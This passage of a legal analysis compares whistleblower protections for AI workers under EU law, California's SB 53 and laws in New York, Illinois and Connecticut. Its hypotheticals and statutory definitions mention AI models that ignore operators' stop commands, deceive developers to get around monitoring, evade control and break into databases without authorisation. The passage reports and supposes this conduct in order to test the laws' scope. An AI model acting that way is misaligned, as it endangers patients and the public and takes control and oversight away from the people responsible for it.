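In practice she would probably dispute that the company had met its duties. Article 55 is worded broadly enough that a disagreement about whether a safeguard works can become one about compliance. She could also say that the company had chosen tests it expected the model to pass, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. She needs only reasonable grounds for either claim. This makes the Directive more useful to AI safety staff than the words "breach of law" suggest, but it favours employees who know how to describe a worry as a failure to comply. An employee gives up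 her protection if she writes honestly that the company followed the rules and the rules are not enough.

Timing can also matter, because the Act's text in ETO Agora, a database of AI laws, excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The employee can report a breach that is very likely to occur if the company plans to release an unassessed model next month, but there may never be a breach if the company intends to keep the model for its own research. Lawyers could dispute how far this exclusion goes, because Article 55 also covers risks that arise from a model's development. However far it goes, the exclusion leaves an awkward gap, since some dangers appear before release, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

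Finally, suppose the employee works in San Francisco. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, the Directive's protection against retaliation covers people whose contracts come under EU law. She can report the same breach as her colleague in Paris, but if the company dismissed her for it, she would have to rely on American law.

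### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in late November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. The Office can ask them follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are. Members of the public can use a separate complaints tool, but must give their names.

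According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether the matter falls within its powers. It should give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Directive gives someone who reports a breach to an EU body the same protection as someone who reports to a national authority.

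The tool accepts some reports that the law does not protect. According to its instructions, which AIWI quotes, people can report possible violations and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The Paris employee whose company met every duty could send in her concern, and the Office might well want to read it. But if her employer then identified and dismissed her, those instructions would not give her a claim under the Directive. The US nuclear regulator creates the same problem when it asks workers to raise any safety concern.

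Anonymity reduces this risk, though less for someone on a small team. It was the tool's main safeguard for the first eight months, because the Directive did not yet automatically cover reports about the AI Act. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, argued that EU product safety rules might already protect some of these reports. He may have been right, but few engineers could have judged whether a language model's behaviour raised a question of product safety law.

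The Commission's page on the tool does not give the number of reports received or their outcomes. The UK's financial regulator publishes such figures every quarter. Without the Commission's figures, readers cannot tell whether the tool's broad invitation to report has brought in useful warnings that a stricter form would have excluded.

### National laws above and below the minimum

Ireland protects more reports than the Directive requires. When it implemented the Directive in 2022, it kept its existing protection for reports of danger to any individual. If the company that met every duty employed its safety team in Dublin, an employee there would be protected for reporting the danger, provided she reasonably believed that the model endangered people. A colleague in a country that had adopted only the Directive's list could send the same memo and have no protection.

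Other countries have fallen short of the Directive's minimum. The Whistleblowing International Network says the Commission's 2024 review found that states had restricted the subjects their laws cover. *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (EU Whistleblowing Monitor, 2026) reports that all 27 member states had passed a law by April 2026, but that none could yet "be considered fully compliant". A worker therefore has to check her national law as well as the Directive, because the national law may protect less than the Directive requires.

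### Arguments about the list

The best argument for the list is that the EU can legislate only on subjects that the member states have assigned to it by treaty. The preamble to the EU directive cites 12 treaty articles as its legal basis, including articles on transport, public health, consumer protection and the environment. The 12 articles correspond closely to the areas on the list. Lawmakers also chose areas where they believed whistleblowers' reports would improve enforcement, according to eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published*.

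This explains the Directive's tie to EU law better than its choice of subjects. For example, the treaties also let the EU legislate on workers' health and safety, but the Directive leaves that subject out.

Supporters can also say that a list gives employers and authorities certainty, because whether a company has broken a named law is usually a clearer question than whether a report serves the public interest. But that question is clearer mainly to lawyers. An engineer may not know which regulation governs what she has seen, or whether that regulation appears in an annex. The *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* by the EESC, an EU advisory committee that represents employers, workers and civil society, drew on visits to five countries. It found that many of the people consulted thought the scope too narrow, and it warned that limiting protection to particular areas of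 EU law may itself create uncertainty and discourage reports. NEIWA (2026), a network of the European authorities that deal with whistleblowers, also calls the limits on subject matter a weakness. Its view carries some weight because its members would have to handle many of the extra reports that a wider law might bring.

The Directive already lets member states allow authorities to close reports that are clearly minor or repeat old information, and to deal with serious breaches first when many reports arrive. A worker whose report is closed as minor is still protected against retaliation. The same approach would work for reports of danger, so the fear of too many reports is a weak reason to exclude them.

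The Commission had until 17 December 2025 to evaluate the Directive and consider extending it to more subjects. It missed that deadline, and the work was still under way at the end of April 2026 (Nowers, 2026, *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*). The Directive specifically mentions workers' health, safety and working conditions as a possible addition. Adding them would help someone in Tibor Baranya's position if the employer broke an EU rule, but it would not help the Paris employee, whose company broke none.

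## California: danger from a catastrophic risk

Until 2026, AI workers in California had to rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5. It protected them if they reported a suspected breach of law, but not if they reported a danger that involved no suspected breach.

Within that limit, the statute is broad. The text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) covers employees in every industry and applies even to trivial breaches. An employee can report a breach to any government agency, to her manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate, and she can refuse to take part in it. Her employer also may not punish a relative who works for it because of her report. An employer that retaliates may owe the worker a penalty of up to $10,000 on top of other remedies.

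SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, protects some workers at some AI companies from retaliation for reporting danger from a catastrophic risk, and lets them sue if it happens. The Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. Others may have qualified without outsiders knowing, because the Act doesn't require developers to publish how much computing they used.

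### Who can report a danger, and what kind

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) contains the new danger clause, section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. The clause bars a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee for disclosing information if she has reasonable cause to believe it reveals a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". The danger must both arise from the company's own activities and result from a catastrophic risk.

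A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Act lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which leads to death, injury or loss of property
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
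- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

LawAI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen weights are lost property. A narrower reading could include only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Both readings probably exclude a product engineer who discovers a dangerous capability while building a feature for customers.

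The list of incidents only determines who counts as a covered employee. A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before it harms anyone, as Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press. The local newsroom had mistaken the list for the things an employee may report. Since three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened, it concluded that the law mostly protects people only after someone is hurt.

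The next condition is reasonable cause to believe, so the employee doesn't have to prove that the danger is real. But the employee's belief must cover every part of the definition, including the number of victims, and someone with excellent evidence that a model is dangerous may only be able to guess how many people it would hurt. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the burden of proof, but Rosenberg is right that the scale of the harm can be hard to establish.

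The phrase "specific and substantial danger" comes from the federal employees' statute, with the adjectives reversed, so an employee will probably face the same questions about likelihood and timing that federal courts ask. The danger must also be to public health or safety, but a catastrophic risk can consist entirely of property damage. For example, the risk that a model acting on its own could steal $2 billion from banks without hurting anyone fits the definition of a catastrophic risk, yet a company could argue that the theft would endanger nobody's health or safety. The employee could reply that public safety includes protection from crime and that the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally. Until a court decides the question, she would be safer reporting an attack that could also shut down hospitals.

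### The listed causes

A catastrophic risk must also arise from a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

LawAI points out that the second item excludes a cyberattack that a person directs, however large. An employee who finds that criminals can use her company's model to disable a city's water supply may therefore have to wait for evidence that the model could do it without human direction.

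Even lawyers who write about the Act can miss this condition. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), from the legal publisher CEB, gives the example of an engineer who notices that an AI system running a regional power grid could overload transformers and cause more than $1 billion in damage. It treats her internal report as protected, which seems doubtful. If the model simply manages the grid badly, it is not helping anyone build a weapon, attacking a computer system or escaping control. To be protected, she would also have to work for the frontier developer, not the power company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* had used a mismanaged electricity grid as an example of a disaster that an early version of the bill would not cover. It suggested a catch-all for any risk above the damage threshold, but the legislature did not adopt it.

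The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and lawful federal government activity. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the last exclusion because the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful but still killed people. The same exclusion could apply to an employee's concern about a military use of her company's model.

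### Forty-nine patients and 200 conversations

The feared event must be one that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A fall in a company's share value does not count towards the $1 billion. None of the federal, British, Irish or EU laws described so far sets a numerical threshold for harm.

Suppose a hospital lets a frontier model adjust the drug pumps of 49 patients. A covered employee at the developer finds that, during a trial, the model ignored commands to stop, and that it could give all 49 patients an overdose. Ignoring those commands would probably count as evading the user's control, which is one of the listed causes. But if nobody else is at risk, the danger clause does not protect her report, because the worst outcome is 49 casualties. If the hospital connects two more patients, the clause does protect her report, even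 though the defect and her evidence are the same.

Most dangers have no such fixed limit, and when the toll is uncertain, the threshold is less strict than it looks. A tester might estimate that a toxin made with a model's help would kill 49 people, but think that anything from 10 to 200 deaths is plausible. She could still have reasonable cause, because the Act requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 casualties, not a forecast of that many. Serious injuries count toward that total just as deaths do, which strengthens her case. She would be wise to put the whole range in her memo, because a company's lawyer could quote the 49 alone against her.

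The harm must also arise from a single incident, so a high total number of victims is not enough. Suppose a chatbot gives some users fatally wrong advice about combining medicines, and an employee expects 200 deaths over the next year, in 200 separate conversations. That is four times the threshold, but each conversation looks like an incident that kills one person. The Act does not define "incident", so she could argue that the release of the faulty chatbot was the incident. But the Act ties the incident to something the model does, and the release is something the company does. LawAI gives a similar warning about a model that threatens hundreds of people through separate channels at different times.

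She would probably also fail the requirement about cause, because a chatbot that gives bad advice in an ordinary conversation has not escaped anyone's control, and a careless mistake is neither murder nor assault. But danger to one user could be enough under the British danger category.

### Reporting a breach instead

An employee who cannot meet these conditions may still be able to report under section 1102.5 that the company broke SB 53, because section 1107.1 expressly preserves that right for employees who are not covered. The product engineer therefore has this option, even though she cannot rely on the danger clause.

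A whistleblower's options depend on the duties in the Act. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It must publish a basic report with each new model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the Office summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

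Suppose the company's release document claims that outside experts tested whether the new model could help with biological weapons, but the product engineer knows they tested only an earlier version. She can report the false statement without estimating how many people the model could kill, or even believing that it is dangerous. LawAI considers this a major success of the Act, because employees who corrected a company's claims about its safety framework previously had no specific duty of this kind to rely on.

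The duty to report incidents also removes the threshold in some cases once harm has occurred. If the model that controls the drug pumps escapes its user's control and kills one patient, the developer has to report a critical safety incident. If it doesn't, any of its employees can report the breach. Before the accident, a covered employee needed reason to fear more than 50 casualties. It is strange for a law intended to prevent disasters to set a lower threshold after someone has died.

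*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* noted that a company could release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 closes that gap by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but this lets each company decide much of what its employees can report. Employees can easily recognise a breach if the framework commits the company to delay a release when a particular test fails, but they will struggle to show one if it promises only "appropriate" safeguards. This gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks.

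A company can also follow its framework and still release a dangerous model. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the Act doesn't require a developer to report the details of a particular risk, or act on it, before harm occurs. If a company describes its assessments truthfully in general terms and keeps its own promises, there may be no breach to report. Ganz and Koch argue that this leaves the burden of warning the government on covered employees, who risk their jobs by doing so.

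The choice between reporting a danger and reporting a breach also affects where an employee can take her concern. Under section 1107.1, she can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate. Luskin finds it unclear whether the Act means the state or federal Attorney General, though it lets employees use the state Attorney General's hotline, which suggests it means the state one. The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. An employee who reports a breach under section 1102.5 can go to any government agency, including that one. But section 1102.5 does not restrict an employer's action against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. If an employee hands over unpublished test results to support her report, her employer could argue that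 this exception applies. Section 1107.1 has no similar exception.

### An internal channel with a different standard

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone she accuses.

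She needs only an honest belief to use this channel, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Suppose a tester misreads a scoring sheet and believes that a model gave full instructions for a nerve agent, when it refused. A careful colleague would have spotted the mistake, but the tester can still use the channel. If the company identifies her, which would not be hard in a team of five, and dismisses her, LawAI concludes that she has no claim under section 1107.1.

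The drafters could have protected her with little downside, because somebody at the company could check the scoring sheet in an hour and the information would stay inside the company. Judge Lynch made a similar argument in Cody Ziparo's railroad case when he held that an honest belief was enough to protect a hazard report. A stricter standard is easier to defend for reports to outside authorities, because a mistaken report could start a government investigation. SB 53 applies the same standard to internal reports and reports to outside authorities.

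### How the clause changed

The *California Report* had suggested that legislators protect reports on more than breaches of law, perhaps using a good-faith standard. SB 53 already had a danger trigger by the time the report appeared in June 2025. The version in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), dated 27 March, protected reports of a "critical risk", an earlier name for catastrophic risk. The legislature then changed almost every part of the clause:

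| | March 2025 bill | Signed Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger | Employees and corporate officers; contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Casualties feared | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Single incident required | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| Other criminal conduct by a model | Any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
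| Extra danger test | None | Specific and substantial danger to public health or safety |
| Breaches an employee can report | False or misleading statements about managing the risk | Any breach of the Act |

Some of these changes helped employees. The legislature halved the casualty threshold. It also added duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, which gives employees more possible breaches to report. The March bill required a company's activities to "result in" the feared harm, while the Act requires only that they materially contribute to it.

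However, the lower threshold does not necessarily make the law broader. The 200 fatal conversations might have qualified under the March version, because 200 exceeded the old threshold and the deaths did not have to come from one incident. The employee would still have needed to show that the chatbot's advice was bad enough to resemble a crime of gross negligence. The report about 49 patients would not have qualified under either version.

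The biggest loss was in who could report. The March version protected contractors and advisers only if their role involved "assessing, managing, or addressing" risk, but it protected employees whatever their role. The signed Act applies almost the same condition to employees and does not protect contractors. The Public Press traced the change for employees to amendments made between 2 and 5 September, less than four weeks before Governor Newsom signed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) noted that removing contractors left outside auditors and red-teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave, without protection. Companies often hire these people to find the dangers that the Act is about. LawAI thinks that some contractors who work full-time for one company could argue in court that they are employees.

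The bill's supporters originally argued for broad protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing in April, described whistleblowers as often "the last line of defense" and explained that most government bodies lacked the expertise to judge these models without insiders. The bill's three sponsoring organisations told the committee that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know about a serious risk. They did not limit this claim to researchers who worked on safety.

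Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of those sponsors, later defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm that could follow if protected insiders revealed proprietary information. Gandhi said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. Wiener said he could not recall the reasons for the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. He said that, as far as he knew, the law was the first to protect reports about safety practices that may not be illegal, but the federal employees' statute has protected such reports since 1978.

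### Is the narrow scope justified?

Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a whistleblower support group that had backed an early draft, told the Public Press that the changes threatened transparency in an industry with few rules. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they cannot tell whether a risk is large enough, especially when the harm is new and uncertain. Luskin expects companies to exploit every qualification in court, which would make cases long and expensive. She suggests that a dismissed worker may do better with an ordinary claim that the dismissal violated public policy. That could help someone whose report falls outside the statute, but such claims are unpredictable, so few employees would want to rely on one when deciding whether to speak up.

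The Act already addresses much of Gandhi's reasonable concern about secrets. The danger clause doesn't protect disclosures to the press or the public. The state's public records law doesn't apply to covered employees' reports, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before they pass the reports on. A narrow definition of danger adds little to these safeguards, because a report about danger to 49 patients need not reveal more than a report about danger to 51. A limit on who can report reduces the number of people who could misuse the law, and LawAI accepts that the people responsible for critical safety incidents are likely to write better-informed reports. But the limit excludes product engineers even when they are well informed.

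AIWI guessed that the legislature also wanted to avoid hundreds of reports about small risks. It doubted that so many would come in, since perhaps only hundreds or a few thousand people could make such reports. Nobody had tested that estimate when the legislature voted, and the industry has grown since. In any case, a numerical threshold is a poor way to limit the number of reports, because the office that receives them can set the minor ones aside.

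The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to making danger a basis for protection. In a letter that the Assembly committee quoted, they argued that existing law was deliberately tied to illegal conduct so that everyone knew which reports it protected. They wrote that researchers who experiment with new technology often disagree about what is risky, and that "specific and substantial danger" is a subjective phrase.

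That is the best argument for keeping to a violation trigger, and the nuclear plant cases show that it can be hard to separate a warning from a professional disagreement. But the casualty threshold does not solve this problem, and the reasonable cause requirement does more to exclude speculation. Two researchers who disagree about whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent will still disagree after reading that the law requires harm to at least 51 people. The threshold excludes small dangers, even well-documented ones, but includes speculative dangers if they are large enough.

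The trade groups also claimed that existing law already covered AI safety. They cited a California statute on unsafe working conditions, but it does not help an employee whose concern is public safety. They said the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, but the Act actually covers reports of fraud and related breaches. It did not protect the employee in *Nielsen* who complained about fire-safety reviews.

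### The first year

The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year from 1 January 2027. It will cover only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so it will leave out concerns that employees raised only inside a company, and employees who stayed silent because they could not estimate the casualties.

California's Department of Technology must also review the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, starting by the same date, and recommend updates. These definitions determine which companies the Act covers. The department does not have to review the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "covered employee". In November 2025 Wiener told the Public Press that he had no plans to amend the law.

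In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should implement the Act, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that frontier models have exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. They expect more such incidents, with worse consequences. A model breaking into a database without human direction may be one of the listed causes of catastrophe. To report the danger under section 1107.1, a covered employee would still need reasonable cause to fear that a single break-in could seriously harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

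## New York, Illinois and Connecticut: AI rules beside general whistleblower laws

California needed a clause protecting AI workers who report dangers because its general statute protects only reports of legal violations. New York and Illinois already protect workers in any industry who report a "substantial and specific danger", so a clause about catastrophic risk would add less there. Connecticut's general law covers reports of illegal conduct but not reports of danger alone.

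The three legislatures did not match their AI clauses to workers' needs. Illinois added a catastrophic-risk clause to a general law that was already broader than the clause, and New York passed its own AI clause and then deleted it. Connecticut's workers had the most to gain, but the clause passed there is narrower than California's and hard to enforce.

### New York's general law

Until 2022, New York's Labor Law section 740 protected an employee only if the employer had broken a law and the violation created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The brake engineer would have failed the first condition because her company's design passed every test. A colleague who found that the company was cheating on its taxes would have failed the second because a false tax return doesn't endanger public health or safety.

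Under an amendment in force since January 2022, either condition is enough. The section now protects an employee who reasonably believes that the employer is breaking a law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger. The engineer can therefore rely on the danger, and her colleague can rely on the breach of law.

Section 740 sets no minimum number of casualties and doesn't list the ways harm must arise. In California, a safety tester who feared that a model would give 49 hospital patients an overdose was just outside the danger clause. In New York, she could use section 740, and so could a product engineer who found the same defect.

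The danger must still be "specific". New York judges may well consult the federal decisions on that word, under which an observed defect is more likely to qualify than a worry about the future.

### The section New York deleted

The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, originally had its own section on retaliation. It protected employees who told the developer or the attorney general about activities that might pose an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm", according to the National Law Review. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, says critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model behaviour.

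Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Davis Polk (2026), another law firm. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one that closely follows California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk. Unlike California's law, the new article has no section on employees.

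For most safety concerns, the deletion took little protection from AI workers. The new article expressly preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so section 740 still applies, and it never required 100 casualties. A report that met the deleted test would usually have concerned a substantial danger anyway.

There are exceptions. A researcher's tests might suggest that her company's next model will be able to help design a pathogen, though she can't say who would use it or when. She could easily describe this as an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the company could argue that it is too speculative to be a specific danger. The deleted section could also have covered a model that put $1 billion of property at risk but no lives. Under section 740, an employee with that concern would need to identify a breach of law or show how the damage would endanger the public.

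As Cooley notes, the original Act prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An employee who objected to such a release could therefore have said that it was unlawful as well as dangerous. The March amendment removed this prohibition and the requirement for a yearly independent audit.

When the final Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, employees will still have much the same breaches to report as in California, although New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. If a company meets all these duties and still releases a dangerous model, an employee will have to rely on the danger trigger.

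### New York's contractors and outside testers

Outside testers probably lost more than employees did. The deleted section expressly covered contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, according to Cooley.

Section 740's basic definition of an employee is someone who works "for and under the control and direction of an employer", as reprinted in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law*. The amendment that took effect in 2022 added former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors. A freelance red-teamer hired directly by a developer should therefore be able to use section 740.

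Her position is weaker if she works for a testing company hired by the developer. Section 740 protects reports about the employer's own activities, but here the danger comes from the developer's model. If the developer complains about her report and the testing company dismisses her, she might have to argue that testing an unsafe model was itself her employer's activity. The deleted section's reference to subcontractors would have given her a better argument. Losing that reference matters, even though it affects fewer people, because developers use outside testers partly to notice what employees may miss.

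### The attorney general asks for reports

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers to report "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct by AI companies (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office accepts confidential complaints through an online portal, according to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms.

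James's request fits the law better than the broad invitations from the US nuclear regulator and the EU's AI Office do, because section 740 covers both dangers and breaches. But section 740 normally requires employees to raise the matter with a supervisor before going to a public body. There are exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger, and an employee should check whether one applies before going straight to the portal.

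It is less clear what James could do about a danger that breaks no law. According to Mondaq, her office cited its powers under the RAISE Act from January, a state data security law and the federal computer-hacking statute, along with her general authority to act against violations. These powers all depend mainly on illegal conduct. A report of a lawful danger could still help her office decide what to investigate or which new laws to propose, but it might not give her grounds to sue.

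On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a new unit to lead enforcement of the state's AI laws, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The RAISE Act will also create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services where any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. The office must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public. This route will often not suit a worker who wants to prevent an accident, because most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already occurred.

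The Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) reports that the New York City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. That would encourage workers to report violations, but a worker who reported a danger that broke no law would get nothing, since there would be no fine to share.

### Illinois: a narrow clause beside a broad one

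The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 20 contains a danger clause much like California's. The state's general Whistleblower Act has had a danger trigger in its current form since January 2025, and it is broader in almost every way:

| | General Whistleblower Act | Section 20 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
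| Who can report | Any employee | Covered employees of frontier developers |
| Belief required | Good faith | Reasonable cause |
| Danger | Substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
| Breach | Any state or federal law, rule or regulation | The AI Act |
| Whom to tell in the company | A supervisor, principal officer or board member | Someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate |

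Both laws also protect reports to government, although section 20 names the particular state and federal authorities.

The belief standard could matter to the tester who misread a scoring sheet. She would have no claim under section 20 or California's danger clause. The general Act requires only a good-faith belief, so she could argue that it protects her. Her argument would fail if an Illinois court, like LawAI, treated good faith and reasonable belief as roughly equivalent.

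Section 20 may cover fewer people than California's clause. LawAI suggested that California's definition of a covered employee could include most information security staff, because the theft of model weights is a loss of property. In Illinois, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so the argument is much weaker there.

### What section 20 adds

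Section 20's most useful addition is a ban on frontier developers entering into contracts that prevent a covered employee from making any disclosure the general Act protects, including reports of smaller dangers. A company could not use a severance agreement to stop a covered employee from telling the state about the risk to the 49 patients, even though section 20's own danger clause doesn't cover that report.

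The new clause also protects a covered employee who takes her concern to the appropriate colleague. If she tells the head of incident response, who is neither her supervisor nor a senior officer, her report may be protected under section 20 but not under the general Act, which lists the permitted recipients. As in California, large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, and a covered employee can use the attorney general's existing hotline for workers.

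The AI Act gives her much less help if the company punishes her. It says it creates no private right of action, and its list of civil penalties does not include retaliation. A covered employee would probably have to sue for her job under the general Act.

The legislature prepared for this by adding a subsection to the general Act on reports of breaches of the AI Act. Unlike the older subsections, it doesn't list the people or bodies an employee may tell, so an employee could argue that it protects a report to a newspaper. But it refers to disclosing "any violation" in good faith, while the older subsections refer to a good-faith belief that there was one. A company could therefore argue that the new subsection applies only if somebody really broke the AI Act. An employee who isn't sure there was a violation would be safer telling a supervisor or a government agency, because the older subsections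 protect her even if she is wrong.

The AI Act's duties will probably help more employees than its danger clause. Illinois kept the yearly independent audit that New York dropped. From 2028, a large developer must give its auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. If managers withhold a failed safety test that the auditor needs, any employee who knows can report the breach without having to show that the model is dangerous. Illinois also lets a company comply by meeting an approved federal standard. If a company chooses this option and then falls short of the standard, it breaches the Illinois Act and employees can report it.

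Section 20 could do some harm if employees think it is their only protection. Companies must give covered employees a notice of their rights under section 20, but the notice does not have to explain the broader rights in the general Act. A tester who reads in the notice that the danger must threaten more than 50 people may decide not to report a risk to 49, even though section 20 preserves her rights under the general Act. The legislature could fix this by requiring the notice to describe both laws.

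A drafting error could also worry someone who wants to stay anonymous. The Act exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the section on employees' reports is Section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, and other exemptions might apply, but until the number is corrected, a requester can argue that these reports are public.

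### Connecticut: a danger clause without loss of control

Connecticut's general whistleblower law, section 31-51m, protects activities such as reporting illegal or suspected illegal conduct to the authorities, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). The brake engineer could not use it unless she suspected illegal conduct. A clause about AI danger therefore gives the state's AI workers a kind of protection they did not have.

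That clause, section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (SB 5, 2026), took effect on 1 October 2026. Like California's clause, it applies to a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger.

The definition of catastrophic risk has the same threshold as California's but includes only two of its three causes. The two are expert-level help with weapons, and cyberattacks or listed crimes without meaningful human oversight. The enacted text omits the third, which is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

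The omission looks odd because Connecticut's definition of a covered employee includes someone responsible for the risk of losing control of a model, if the loss of control results in death or injury. Such an employee may therefore qualify to use the clause but find that it does not cover that risk.

Often she could describe the danger in another way. If a model that has escaped control would attack a hospital's computers, she can report the likely cyberattack. An accident would be harder to report. Suppose a model that manages a city's water treatment starts to ignore its operators, and she fears that a mistake in its calculations will poison hundreds of people. In California or Illinois, she could say that the model has evaded its user's control. In Connecticut, she would have to argue that the poisoning would be murder or assault if a person did it, even though the model might only have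 made a mistake.

The definition of a cyberattack narrows the clause further, because the model must both gain unauthorised access and impair a system, a program or data. A model that broke into a database and only copied its contents would not meet that definition, although an employee might be able to describe the copying as theft.

### Connecticut's penalty and its other rules

The clause also may not cover every act of retaliation. It forbids a developer from adopting or enforcing a rule, policy or contract that lets managers punish a covered employee for reporting. A company with no such policy could argue that a manager who dismissed a tester for reporting, on his own initiative, did not break the law. The legislative analysis summarises the clause as a ban on disciplining whistleblowers, which is surely what lawmakers wanted, but a court would start with the enacted words.

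The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation. Even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer takes in about that much every minute. The attorney general can also ask for a court order, which would be a more serious threat. The order remains in force while the company appeals, so an order to reinstate a dismissed tester could help her long before the case ended. However, section 2 does not expressly let the tester sue, and she may have to persuade the attorney general to bring the case.

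Frontier AI workers in Connecticut also have fewer possible breaches to report than those in the other states. Section 2 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, and large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel by 1 January 2027. But section 2 doesn't require companies to publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments or report incidents. Nor does a company violate it by misleading the public about a model's dangers, though that may break another law.

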